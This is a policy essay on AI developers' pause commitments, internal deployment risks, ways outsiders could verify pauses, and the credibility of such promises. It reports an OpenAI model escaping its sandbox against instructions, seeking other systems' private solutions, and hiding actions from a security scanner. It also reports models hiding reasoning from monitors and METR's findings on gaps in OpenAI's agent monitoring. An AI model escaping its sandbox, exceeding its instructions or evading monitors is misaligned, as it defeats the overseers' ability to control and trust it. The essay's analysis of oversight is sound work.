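Whether these risks outweigh those of ordinary misuse depends on what is wrong with the model. If a model is good at hacking but follows instructions, keeping it inside the company is probably safer, because the main danger is a customer who wants to attack somebody. Internal use is riskier if the model exceeds its instructions, because it would be close to the developer's code, training systems and internal messages. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, reports this kind of problem with GPT-6.1 Astra.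 OpenAI withheld the model after it became more persistent at completing tasks, and said it had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour.

### The case for using it anyway

Researchers have to run a model to learn how to control it. They need to study its behaviour, train it to follow instructions better and test whether their monitoring works. A strong model can also find weaknesses in the company's security, as OpenAI's did during the September pause.

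Safety work is a good reason to allow some internal use, but it accounted for a small share of Anthropic's compute. In one week of July 2026, it took about 6% of the company's research and development compute and about 12% of the compute for AI-driven research. Anthropic calls these estimates conservative and says safety research often needs people more than chips. Even if safety's true share of the compute for AI-driven research were double, about three-quarters would have gone to other work. A developer could therefore exempt safety work from an internal-use pause and still stop most of the activity. Anthropic's trial rule of waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones includes this kind of exemption.

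Developers also say they watch their internal models closely. At Anthropic, an automated monitor checks every action by an agent on its main internal platform before it takes effect. In August the monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or at least 21,000 actions. A second system examines the agents' work afterwards. It flags around 100,000 transcripts a week, or one to two in every thousand, and passes the 50 most serious to people.

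Those figures imply that the agents produce 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, so this system sends roughly one in every one to two million to people. Nobody could read them all, and most are presumably harmless, but this means other AI systems do almost all of the close supervision. The figures also count only what the monitors caught. To estimate what they miss, the company would have to plant violations and count how many go undetected.

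### OpenAI's long-horizon model

The clearest pause in internal use in 2026 involved the OpenAI model that disproved the Erdős conjecture. OpenAI had trained it to work independently for very long periods. When earlier models met a restriction, they usually stopped and went back to the user, but this one often kept looking for a way around it.

In the training contest, for example, OpenAI had told the model to post its results only to Slack, but the contest's instructions called for a public submission. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, then made the submission. In another task, it tried to get hold of other systems' private solutions and hid part of what it was doing from a security scanner. Each step could look acceptable on its own, so software that approved or blocked single actions didn't detect the pattern. OpenAI's tests before internal deployment hadn't revealed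 these problems either.

OpenAI stopped internal access and made four changes. It built new tests from the incidents, trained the model to remember instructions during long tasks, let users see more of what the model was doing, and added a monitor that follows a whole session. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the model continue if the alarm seems false. This leaves the decision to someone who wants the task finished and may know little about security.

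Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. In one missed case, the model tried without good reason to connect to other employees' machines, but failed. Some security teams would not consider that minor. OpenAI did not report what share of the bad actions the safeguards caught, and warned that a model doesn't always misbehave in the same way when a situation is replayed.

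OpenAI restored limited access for staff several weeks before it published its account on 20 July, and it reported no serious circumvention since restoring it. It didn't say how long the pause had lasted, so outsiders can't estimate how much the company lost by it. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon described the model as well loved and said the company had sacrificed "internal acceleration" by taking it down. The pause deserves some credit because OpenAI accepted that loss when no law required it and no customers were complaining.

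OpenAI concludes that developers should give a model limited access, watch it closely and learn from what goes wrong. The episode partly supports this, because internal use exposed faults that the tests had missed. But the company learned about one of them only after the model had reached the public internet. The unauthorised contest entry hurt nobody, but OpenAI acknowledges that missed failures may have greater consequences as models take on more complex tasks.

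In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, Mowshowitz praised OpenAI for taking the model offline and describing the failures candidly, but he objected to treating the failures as separate faults to patch. If a model regularly works around its instructions to finish a task, he argued, better monitoring won't be enough once the model gets better at evading it. He would accept learning from internal use if OpenAI used it to find and fix the underlying cause. Training the model to remember its instructions may be a step toward that, but it doesn't help when a model remembers a restriction and works around it anyway, as this one did with the scanner.

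The pause also did not cover models in testing. A day after describing the pause, OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in, which began in a security evaluation. A pause that covers only employees' practical work would not have stopped that evaluation.

### Reviews before staff may use a model

OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research into internal deployment. During research, it relies mainly on isolating the model, because it can't yet be confident of the model's behaviour. Once employees use the model for practical work, with wider access, the company relies more on the model's alignment and on controls in the surrounding software. OpenAI also monitors every internal deployment in which a model uses tools. Its Safety Advisory Group "may" examine the resulting decisions, which suggests it doesn't examine all of them.

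Companies probably set a lower bar for internal use than for release. When OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the company wanted development to be safe in both settings, "but when we ship it to users, we have an extremely high bar", according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. A lower bar may be reasonable, since a company can watch a few thousand employees more closely than millions of customers and can withdraw the model faster. But it also means that staff can keep using a model that failed the release review.

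OpenAI's written framework leaves a similar gap. Its promise about "High" models covers only deployment, unlike its stricter rule for "Critical" ones, so whether it limits use by staff depends on what "deploy" means, and OpenAI has used the word in different ways. Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 passed and proposed legal texts in the United States and the European Union and found that in most of them "deploy" could cover more than public or commercial release. Some definitions explicitly include internal use. Even where a text could cover internal use, a court or regulator may not read it that way.

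Anthropic's most specific announced limit is the 14-day wait. It gives staff time to find problems, but waiting two weeks is not evidence that a model is safe. Anthropic could strengthen the rule by naming the tests the model must pass in that time. The wait also restricts only one use of the model, so it is not a full pause on internal use.

External safety testing has sometimes finished only after a company's staff had begun using the model widely. The Future of Life Institute (2025) surveyed developers on whether external safety tests came before or after broad internal deployment. One said that outsiders had finished all their tests for scheming, hacking and situational awareness (a model's knowledge of its own circumstances) beforehand, while another said that external testing had finished only afterwards. These answers are more than a year old, and both companies may have changed their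 practice since.

Stix and colleagues recommended that safety frameworks explicitly cover internal use and include tests for scheming before that use begins. They also wanted companies to give staff different levels of access according to need, and to create a board and a technical team to supervise internal deployment. They drew partly on the rules for dangerous biological agents, new chemicals and pesticides, under which organisations already limit which staff may handle a substance. OpenAI's separate review stage partly meets the first recommendation.

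### Keeping the strongest models inside for good

In November 2026, Mills reported that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their companies' strongest unreleased models could be made safe for the public. She had spoken to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. Some thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models entirely. Another option under discussion was to keep frontier models for internal use instead of releasing them. That is a lot of sources for such a story, but they are anonymous, and their number doesn't show what share of either company agrees with them.

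Her sources gave two main reasons. RL makes models better at gaming their rewards, including by getting round safety restrictions. And the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it to satisfy the monitors. The second claim, if true, is as much a reason to worry about internal use as about release, because the case for internal use depends on being able to monitor the model.

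Some people favour a compromise in which companies keep their models in-house and sell products built on them for business, science and mathematics. This would earn revenue while giving customers less direct access to the models. It would also leave the internal risks in place, according to researchers cited in Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*.

OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases, which doesn't address the worry about internal use. Anthropic addressed it more directly: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Its spokesperson said the company's responsibility begins in training and covers its own use of models, and that it may hold back even when this is costly. The spokesperson gave the delay to pretraining as an example. That delay limits what Anthropic will build next but doesn't restrict what staff can do with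 models they already have.

Neither company has announced that it will keep all of its next-generation models internal, as Exame (2026) pointed out. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra a week before the Axios report, and the day before the report it began offering a version of another new model, GPT-6.2 Sol, in ChatGPT.

Stix and colleagues had predicted in 2025 that developers might cut back on releases for a different reason, to keep their best research tool away from competitors. A company with that motive would want its own researchers to use the model as much as possible, while a company that withheld a model out of fear of it would have good reason to restrict its researchers too.

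## What outsiders can check about each kind of pause

To check whether a developer kept a promise to pause, an outsider needs evidence of whether the trigger occurred and different evidence of whether the developer then stopped what it had promised to stop.

### Signs of a broken pause

Outsiders would notice a public release almost at once, but a release to a few partners could stay hidden much longer because their contracts may forbid them to talk about it. A developer could also put the withheld model inside another product under a different name. Users might notice the improvement but would have trouble proving where it came from.

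A training pause is much harder to check. The company normally gives the chips other work, so its data centre looks busy whether or not training has stopped. The useful evidence is inside the company: the software that assigns jobs to chips, the dates on checkpoints, and what the engineers know. The public mostly has to rely on announcements. It learned of OpenAI's 1 October restart only three weeks later, as Singh reported, and could not have known if the company had resumed a few days before that date.

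Outsiders can sometimes rule out a breach of a scaling pause, because a run above a high limit takes so many chips. Suppose the limit is 10^26 FLOP and each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, roughly what an H100 manages in a large run. A company with 10,000 chips would need about 290 days to reach the limit, while one with 100,000 would need about 29 days. An analyst who knows that a company has only 10,000 chips can therefore be fairly sure that it hasn't broken the limit in the past six months. This doesn't help with the largest developers, which could reach the limit within weeks. Chip counts help even less if the limit is on capabilities or perplexity, and perplexity scores are hard to compare between companies.

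Internal use leaves the fewest traces that outsiders can see. A few hundred engineers can use a model on servers that already run many others without customers noticing. Access logs or a colleague who knew would reveal a breach of a pause, but the public has no access to either. The public learned that OpenAI's long-horizon model had escaped its sandbox only when the company published an account at least ten weeks later.

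### Counting chips

Most research on verification concerns treaties between countries. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, note that governments could use many of the same methods on companies. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) identifies ten methods and groups them by the circumstances in which a country could use them. Some need no cooperation from the other country, and others work only if that country lets inspectors in.

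A chip inventory is a simple starting point. Manufacturers record each chip's serial number and buyer, and owners report every chip they move, sell or scrap. Inspectors then visit data centres and check a random selection of serial numbers against the inventory. If many chips are missing, their owner may be using them elsewhere for a forbidden training run.

Smugglers and front companies can evade a chip inventory, which also misses chips that changed hands before the record began. Shavit (2023) warned in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* that governments might be unable to locate some of the hundreds of thousands of data-centre chips already sold, and manufacturers have sold millions more since.

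Ambiguous results also take a lot of time and money to resolve. When the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, gets an ambiguous result at a nuclear facility, it commonly recounts the whole inventory, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). The agency calls this "time consuming and costly".

Companies already count their own chips, but the supply-chain monitoring Shavit wanted is still a proposal. Even a perfect inventory wouldn't show what the chips were doing.

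### Measuring power and network traffic

A data centre with 100,000 H100s draws roughly 140 megawatts, including cooling, so its electricity supplier will notice it. The pattern of demand also gives clues about whether the chips are training a model. In a large pretraining run, thousands of chips work in step and often wait for one another. When Meta trained Llama 3, this could change the data centre's power demand by tens of megawatts in an instant. When chips are serving customers instead, power demand usually changes more gradually over the day.

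Network traffic is probably more informative. Chips in the same training run constantly exchange results, while running a finished model needs far less communication between chips, as Shavit points out. A monitor could distinguish one huge run from thousands of small jobs by measuring how much data passed between groups of chips, without reading any of it.

A developer could disguise its power use with batteries, or by having chips do pointless calculations while they wait. It could also choose training methods that need less communication. Reinforcement learning is harder to spot because much of it resembles the work of serving customers.

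Power meters and satellite images are already in use, but outsiders don't routinely see the traffic inside a developer's data centre. Monitors that both sides could trust have only been proposed so far.

### Re-running part of a training record

Shavit's plan would let inspectors check a training run without forcing the developer to reveal its data or its model. It works like this:

1. From time to time, each chip's built-in software records a fingerprint of the model parameters in the chip's memory. The fingerprint is a hash, a short code that changes if the parameters change but doesn't reveal them. Security features in the hardware show that the software is genuine.
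2. The developer keeps a record of every training run, including its data, settings and intermediate checkpoints.
3. Inspectors pick chips at random, read their fingerprints, and ask the developer for the training record that explains each one.
4. The inspectors and the developer securely verify the record, for instance by repeating part of the training from a saved checkpoint. If the record is genuine, the training should lead to the parameters behind the fingerprint.
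5. The inspectors compare the record with the rule, which might limit total compute, certain kinds of data or the share of RL.

A fingerprint that no record explains is evidence of a hidden run.

The inspectors don't have to examine every chip. If a hidden run used a fraction *f* of the company's chips, and the inspectors pick *n* chips at random, the chance that they pick at least one from the run is:

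1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

Suppose the company has a million chips. To have a 99% chance of catching a run that used 100,000 of them, inspectors need to examine only 44 chips. For a run that used 10,000, they need 459. The real numbers would be higher, because some chips in the run might not have recorded a useful fingerprint.

This method suits a scaling pause best, since the records show how much compute each run used. It could also confirm a training pause if the fingerprints carried dates that the developer couldn't alter. It would be less useful for an internal-use pause, because a fingerprint might show that a chip had a certain model in its memory, but not whether the safety team was testing the model or an engineer was using it to write code.

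A developer could get around the scheme by tampering with the chips' software or by using older chips that don't have it. The scheme also leaves out small runs and consumer chips, so it would miss some fine-tuning. A developer that broke the rule could also copy the resulting model without detection.

The system remains a proposal. Shavit described it as a high-level design with several unsolved problems, including how to prove that a training record is genuine. Scher and Thiergart found that many of the ideal technical tools weren't yet feasible, but that closer access, such as physical inspections of data centres, could often replace them.

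### Inspectors and whistleblowers

An inspector inside the company can read the job records, compare them with the electricity bills, and ask engineers about anything odd. Countries have accepted similarly intrusive inspections. Shavit notes that under the START nuclear treaties, Russia let Americans inspect its missiles at random to be certain that the United States was keeping to the same limits.

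But a company may show inspectors only some of its systems or move work to another site. It may also have more records than inspectors can read. After the Hugging Face break-in, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered far less reliable than human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' output was often missing key details, wrong or overconfident.

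Employees can report things that no inspector thought to ask about. If a company secretly broke an internal-use pause, outsiders might learn of it only from employees. But a company can make a leak less likely by telling few people about a project, and employees who own valuable shares have a reason to keep quiet.

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, protects some employees who report catastrophic risks, but staff may not feel protected. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three employees, saying they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Balesni said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Even if OpenAI's account is right, the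 firings have probably made its staff more careful about talking to evaluators.

### Showing that the trigger occurred

A release pause is the easiest kind for outsiders to observe, but it can be very hard for them to check whether the conditions for one have been met. To show that a developer should have held a model back, they need to know what the model can do and how well its safeguards work. They can test the model themselves once it is on sale, but by then the harm may have begun, and blocked requests can hide the model's underlying abilities. If the developer withholds the model, they can't test it.

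Evaluators with special access also struggle. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and found that the result depended heavily on how METR detected and treated the model's cheating. If OpenAI had promised to pause at a certain score, people could have disagreed about whether the model had reached it. OpenAI's communications and legal team also had to approve METR's post about the evaluation.

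Evaluators sometimes don't get to test the final product. OpenAI said it had fixed a problem with GPT-5.5's safeguards against hacking, but Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute couldn't properly test the final version to verify the fix. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR for *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that test results are hard to apply beyond the test's settings.

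A vague trigger adds to these difficulties. Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. METR spent several months studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. It estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but said she was reading her colleagues' report, thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

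Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions. But he said that in the coming weeks the company would publish its own analysis of where it stood compared with the policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

Readers can't settle the matter from the published evidence. Anthropic showed METR test scores from its unreleased models and let it interview researchers, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers speed up, which is a legitimate safety concern as well as a commercial one. Publishing everything wouldn't end the dispute, because people would still have to decide how much acceleration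 counts as "dramatic".

Outsiders can more easily confirm the trigger for a pause when it is an incident outside the company, because the victim may have its own evidence. According to Singh, OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents. Those organisations could check parts of OpenAI's account against their own records.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic

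In September 2026, Amodei pledged to bring in evaluators with access like an employee's, and Altman soon matched the pledge. Anthropic named its first evaluator on 18 September in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic wrote that embedded evaluators could watch models develop during training, speak to employees and verify that the company was keeping its safety commitments. An embedded evaluator with full access could check all four kinds of pause.

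Accenture, a consulting firm, is an awkward choice for this job because it is also a business partner of Anthropic, the company it evaluates. The two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of evaluation.

METR has a stronger arrangement with Anthropic. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started work at the company. The team's six members have company hardware, office space and access broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They can publish without Anthropic's approval, and Anthropic can redact only limited categories of information, such as customer data and certain details of model architecture. If Anthropic redacts something, METR can say what kind of information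 it was and whether METR agrees with the removal.

METR was the only evaluator with this much access when the scheme began, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Evaluators in a middle tier have less access but can also publish without approval. SecureBio, a biosafety non-profit, is in the lowest tier and needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

As late as 5 October, both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this wasn't an accurate description of all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval rights over full reports. The companies feared that evaluators might take their secrets to rivals. This conflict is hard to avoid for a training pause, because an evaluator would need to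 publish the size, purpose and start date of a planned run to show that it had stopped, and those details are valuable secrets.

### The METR and Redwood inspection at OpenAI

OpenAI piloted a form of embedded evaluation before the September promises. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could see internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. They worked under escort on OpenAI's devices, which never left the building.

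METR examined how much agent activity OpenAI monitored and whether an agent could evade the monitoring. For models at least as powerful as GPT-5.5, METR estimated that only about 75–94% of agent traffic was eligible for monitoring, as CNA reported in *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system*. It also found that an agent could have hidden hundreds of its recent actions, and that two settings could switch off monitoring for new agents. Another weakness could have let coding agents bypass their restrictions and do anything the person running them was allowed to do.

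OpenAI told the researchers that it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this when they published their findings on 22 October, 72 days after the inspection ended. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which the company could redact sensitive information. The researchers couldn't independently disclose what it had redacted.

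If up to a quarter of the traffic from strong models can escape monitoring, a company that pauses internal use of a model may have trouble proving, even to itself, that nobody is using it. The monitoring system is designed to detect misbehaviour, not to track who uses which model, but a system that tracked use would probably have similar gaps.

The researchers were on site in the weeks before OpenAI announced its first pause, but their job was to test the monitoring. The published results don't confirm that any training stopped.

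### OpenAI's embedded assessors

According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI promised four assessors "deep access" to its internal models and systems when it announced its own embedded assessments on 16 November. The promise covers model checkpoints, source code and training data where an evaluation needs them.

Each assessor has a narrow task. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run to date. Apollo will examine whether models could covertly work against the company and whether its safeguards would detect this. Transluce will review the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will study the models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz points out that none of them is assigned to check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. METR might be able to tell from the checkpoints whether the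 RL run had continued during a pause, but nobody has asked it to.

The assessors also have much less freedom than employees. None of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack, and only two seem able to talk to staff, according to Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, quoted by Boise State Public Radio in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo finds independent evidence, though it can disclose that OpenAI refused.

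These terms would make it difficult to report a secret breach of a pause. An engineer who knew that a run had restarted could not tell an assessor without the company knowing, and the company could then decline to confirm the engineer's account. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, that no standards yet exist for such work, and that it expects to work more closely with assessors over time.

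Anthropic and OpenAI had both promised embedded evaluators. By late November, at least METR's were in place at Anthropic, while OpenAI had started with more limited pilots. Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI had made only the weaker pledge, in the September White House accord, to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator.

California may obtain evidence through the lawsuit it filed against OpenAI in November. Its attorney general said the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control. A court can order a company to hand over internal records, including those of its training runs, but this usually takes many months.

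### What the laws require on internal use

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) compares three sets of rules. One of these, California's SB 53, requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its oversight. They must also send the state a quarterly summary of their assessments of these risks. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

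New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires confidential quarterly summaries and a framework that covers internal use. Developers that sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to produce a report on each model that describes its use, including any part it has played in developing other models. They must also report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity.

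None of these provisions requires a developer to announce that it has started or ended an internal-use pause. An 11-day pause like OpenAI's in September could begin and end between two quarterly summaries. SB 53 and the EU code don't specify which details about internal use a developer must give, and SB 53 doesn't directly require anyone outside the company to check them.

Charnock and colleagues propose that developers report on their internal models every 90 days, or sooner if their use of them changes significantly. Developers would publish a general account and give sensitive details to regulators or trusted evaluators. The reports would cover what the models can do, what staff use them for, what safeguards apply and who has access. They would also give the share of internal computing used to run these models, averaged over a month, which would be especially useful for checking a pause.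 If staff stopped using the models for 11 days out of 30 and otherwise carried on as usual, the computing used to run them should fall by roughly a third. The published share would fall too, unless other internal use dropped at the same time.

A developer could still report false numbers. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge this but think companies have only weak incentives to mislead, because their reports leave a written record that regulators can use against them. That is probably true of routine reports, but it is less reassuring when a company is under pressure to break an expensive promise. The record is also of little use if nobody can compare it with the company's logs. METR has begun some of this work. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have each given it access to their most capable internal models for a joint assessment of the risks of using them internally.

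The table shows what outsiders could see of each pause in late 2026. The delays listed are for evidence of whether the activity stopped. Evidence of what triggered the pause can take longer.

| Kind of pause | What outsiders can see | Who can see it | Typical delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release pause | Whether customers can use the model | Anyone, or only partners if the release is limited | Hours for a public release, possibly months for a quiet one |
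| Training pause | Company announcements; checkpoints and job records | The public sees announcements; evaluators with enough access can see the records | About three weeks for the end of OpenAI's September pause; possibly days for evaluators |
| Scaling pause | Chips, power and construction, which show whether a forbidden run is possible | Chip suppliers, electricity companies and satellite analysts | Often visible months before a run, but the run itself may stay hidden |
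| Internal-use pause | Access logs, staff accounts and summaries of internal risks | Employees, some embedded evaluators and, for the summaries, regulators | Immediate for some employees, up to three months for regulators, and no fixed limit for the public |

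## Why some pause promises are easier to keep than others

Some pauses cost a developer far more than others, and some are far easier for outsiders to check. These two differences are the basis of an argument that outsiders should trust some pause promises more than others:

1. A developer keeps a promise to pause when the loss it expects from breaking the promise, plus its own benefit from pausing, is at least as large as the cost of keeping it.
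2. The four kinds of pause differ in cost and in how likely outsiders are to notice a breach.
3. So promises to make these pauses differ in credibility.

The two premises don't quite establish the conclusion, because the differences could cancel out. If the most expensive pause were also the easiest to check, a promise to make it might be as credible as any other. Finding out whether this happens requires some numbers.

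### Why a sincere promise can fail

Sometimes the best plan today includes a step that will no longer look best when the time comes to take it. Economists call this time inconsistency. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) illustrates it with a flood plain. A government would prefer that nobody built houses there, so it says it won't pay for dams. But people know the government will want to protect the houses once they exist, so they build them, and the government then builds the dams.

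The government in this example considers the whole future each time it decides. But by the time it makes its later decision, people have already acted on what they expected it to do, and it can't change that. It would do better to ban building on the plain at the start. The economists who awarded Kydland and Prescott the 2004 Nobel Prize considered this problem the paper's key insight.

A developer gets much of the benefit of a promise to pause when it makes the promise. Worried researchers agree to work there, customers feel reassured, and lawmakers see less need to act. Most of the disadvantages come later, if the condition for pausing is met, and by then the developer already has the researchers and the customers. A developer can mean the promise when it makes it and still sincerely decide months later that pausing would be a mistake.

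Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) describes one way to make a commitment believable, which is to change your own incentives where others can see it. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who says he won't pay more than $16,000. The seller has no reason to believe him. But if the buyer first makes an enforceable bet with someone else that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000, a price of $17,000 would cost him $22,000. That is more than the house is worth to him, so his stated limit becomes his real one.

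AI developers mostly back their pause promises with their reputations. Schelling thought this could work, but only if other people know both what somebody promised and what happened afterwards. He also warned, in discussing threats, that any room for discretion makes a commitment less believable. In 1950 the American agency that ran the Marshall Plan said it would give more aid to countries with sound policies and less to the others. It hadn't settled how much each country would otherwise have received, so nobody could tell afterwards whether it had rewarded or punished anyone. Outsiders have the same difficulty when a developer says it has delayed a model that never had a public release date.

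### A condition for keeping a promise

The first premise can be written as:

B + pR ≥ C

- B is the developer's own benefit from pausing, such as avoiding an accident.
- p is the chance that outsiders detect a breach.
- R is what the developer loses if they do, for example because customers or staff leave.
- C is the cost of keeping the promise from now on.

B leaves out the benefit to everyone except the developer, so a pause can fail the condition even when it is well worth making for the world. While testing its defences during the September pause, OpenAI found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. The flaw could have let attackers run their own code on affected systems, according to The Straits Times. Most of the benefit of fixing it went to the people who run those systems, so the fix adds little to OpenAI's B.

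The following comparison uses invented values. Each week of delay costs the developer $135 million, as in the earlier example of a company that earns $70 billion a year. R is $2 billion, roughly what the company would lose if 3% of its business went elsewhere for a year. B is zero, meaning the developer sees no benefit to itself from pausing.

| Promise | Cost of keeping it | Chance of detection needed | Chance of detection assumed | Does the developer keep it? |
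|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold a finished model for 13 weeks | $1.75 billion | 0.88 | Nearly 1 | Yes |
| Halt training for 13 weeks, delaying the next model by as long | $1.75 billion | 0.88 | 0.3 | No |
| Restrict internal use for 13 weeks, slowing research by 15% | $263 million | 0.13 | 0.1 | No, but only just |
| Stop scaling for a year | $7 billion | More than 1 | Any | No |

The developer keeps the release pause because it would almost certainly be caught breaking it. But it would lose at most $2 billion by breaking it, so it won't keep a pause longer than about 15 weeks. If it can use the spare chips for research, the pause costs only the $81 million a week calculated earlier, and the limit rises to about 25 weeks.

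A training pause costs the developer as much as a release pause of the same length, but a 30% chance of losing $2 billion is an expected loss of only $600 million. That is enough to make the developer keep a promise to pause for about four weeks. It would therefore keep a 13-week release pause but break a 13-week training pause.

The internal-use pause fails so narrowly that the result is almost uninformative. Slowing research by 15% for 13 weeks loses about two weeks of progress, and the developer would keep the promise if the slowdown were 11%. If staff relied on the newest model as heavily as in the earlier example, where it cut development from six months to four, giving it up would slow research by a third. Keeping the promise would then cost $585 million, and the developer would do so only if the chance of detection were at least 0.29.

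A promise to pause scaling isn't credible however closely outsiders watch, because breaking it openly on the first day would cost the developer less than keeping it. This may be too pessimistic, since a pause would also save the developer money on its next generation of models. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* cites Reed Albergotti, an editor at Semafor, who argues that a slowdown would suit the developers because each new model costs more than the last. If the pause saved $5.5 billion, its net cost would be about $1.5 billion, and a 0.76 chance of detecting a violation would be enough to make the promise credible. But a company with long contracts for chips, like Anthropic, can't avoid much of that spending.

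In all four calculations, C is a future cost, so a promise to pause for a fixed time gets easier to keep as the pause goes on. Nine weeks into the 13-week training halt, the remaining four weeks cost $540 million, which is less than the expected loss of $600 million, so a developer that has got that far will finish. An open-ended pause may not get easier to keep, because after nine weeks the developer may still expect many more.

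### Trying other values

The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | 13-week release pause | 13-week training halt | 13-week internal-use pause | One-year scaling pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original values | Keeps | Breaks | Breaks | Breaks |
| R falls to $1 billion | Breaks | Breaks | Breaks | Breaks |
| R rises to $4 billion | Keeps | Breaks | Keeps | Breaks |
| Outsiders have a 90% chance of detecting any breach | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps | Breaks |
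| B rises to $1.2 billion | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps | Breaks |

Better detection would make the training pause more credible than doubling R would, because outsiders start with little chance of noticing a breach. This is the strongest argument for giving evaluators access to job records. That access would add little to the credibility of the deployment pause, which everyone can already check.

R is the hardest quantity to estimate. According to UA.News, Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion when it listed its shares in November. If a broken promise lowered that by 1%, shareholders would lose about $15 billion, more than twice the cost of the scaling pause. But a year without a new generation of models might lower it by far more. Including changes in share price therefore increases both R and C, and doesn't obviously strengthen the case for keeping the promise.

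A developer may also lose very little by breaking a promise. Nick Reese, a former Department of Homeland Security official interviewed for *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026), said people don't tolerate airline crashes but "do tolerate significant AI failures". If customers keep buying from a developer after its model breaks into another company, they may also stay if it ends a pause early.

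Developers could raise R by making themselves legally liable. Schelling pointed out that a company benefits from being open to lawsuits, because otherwise nobody would lend it money or sign a contract with it. Tech Trenches doubts most of what Anthropic says about its delayed training run, but accepts that the company did move something. Anthropic had mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus it filed in October, and a false statement there carries legal risk. But reporting one delay in a prospectus doesn't oblige the company to delay again.

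### How an incident changes the calculation

A developer that sees almost no benefit in pausing may quickly change its mind after an incident. Suppose its agents break into another company, and it now sees a 30% chance that further training will lead to a second break-in, which would cost it $4 billion. If a 13-week halt would prevent this, the benefit of pausing, B, rises from zero to $1.2 billion. Adding the expected loss of $600 million from breaking a promise gives $1.8 billion, slightly more than the $1.75 billion that the halt costs, so the developer now has a financial reason to keep a promise that it would have broken before the incident.

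Most of the change would happen without the promise, though. With B at $1.2 billion, the developer would halt for almost nine weeks without a promise and about 13 weeks with one. To learn whether a developer keeps its word, outsiders need to see a pause that lasts longer than the developer would have chosen anyway.

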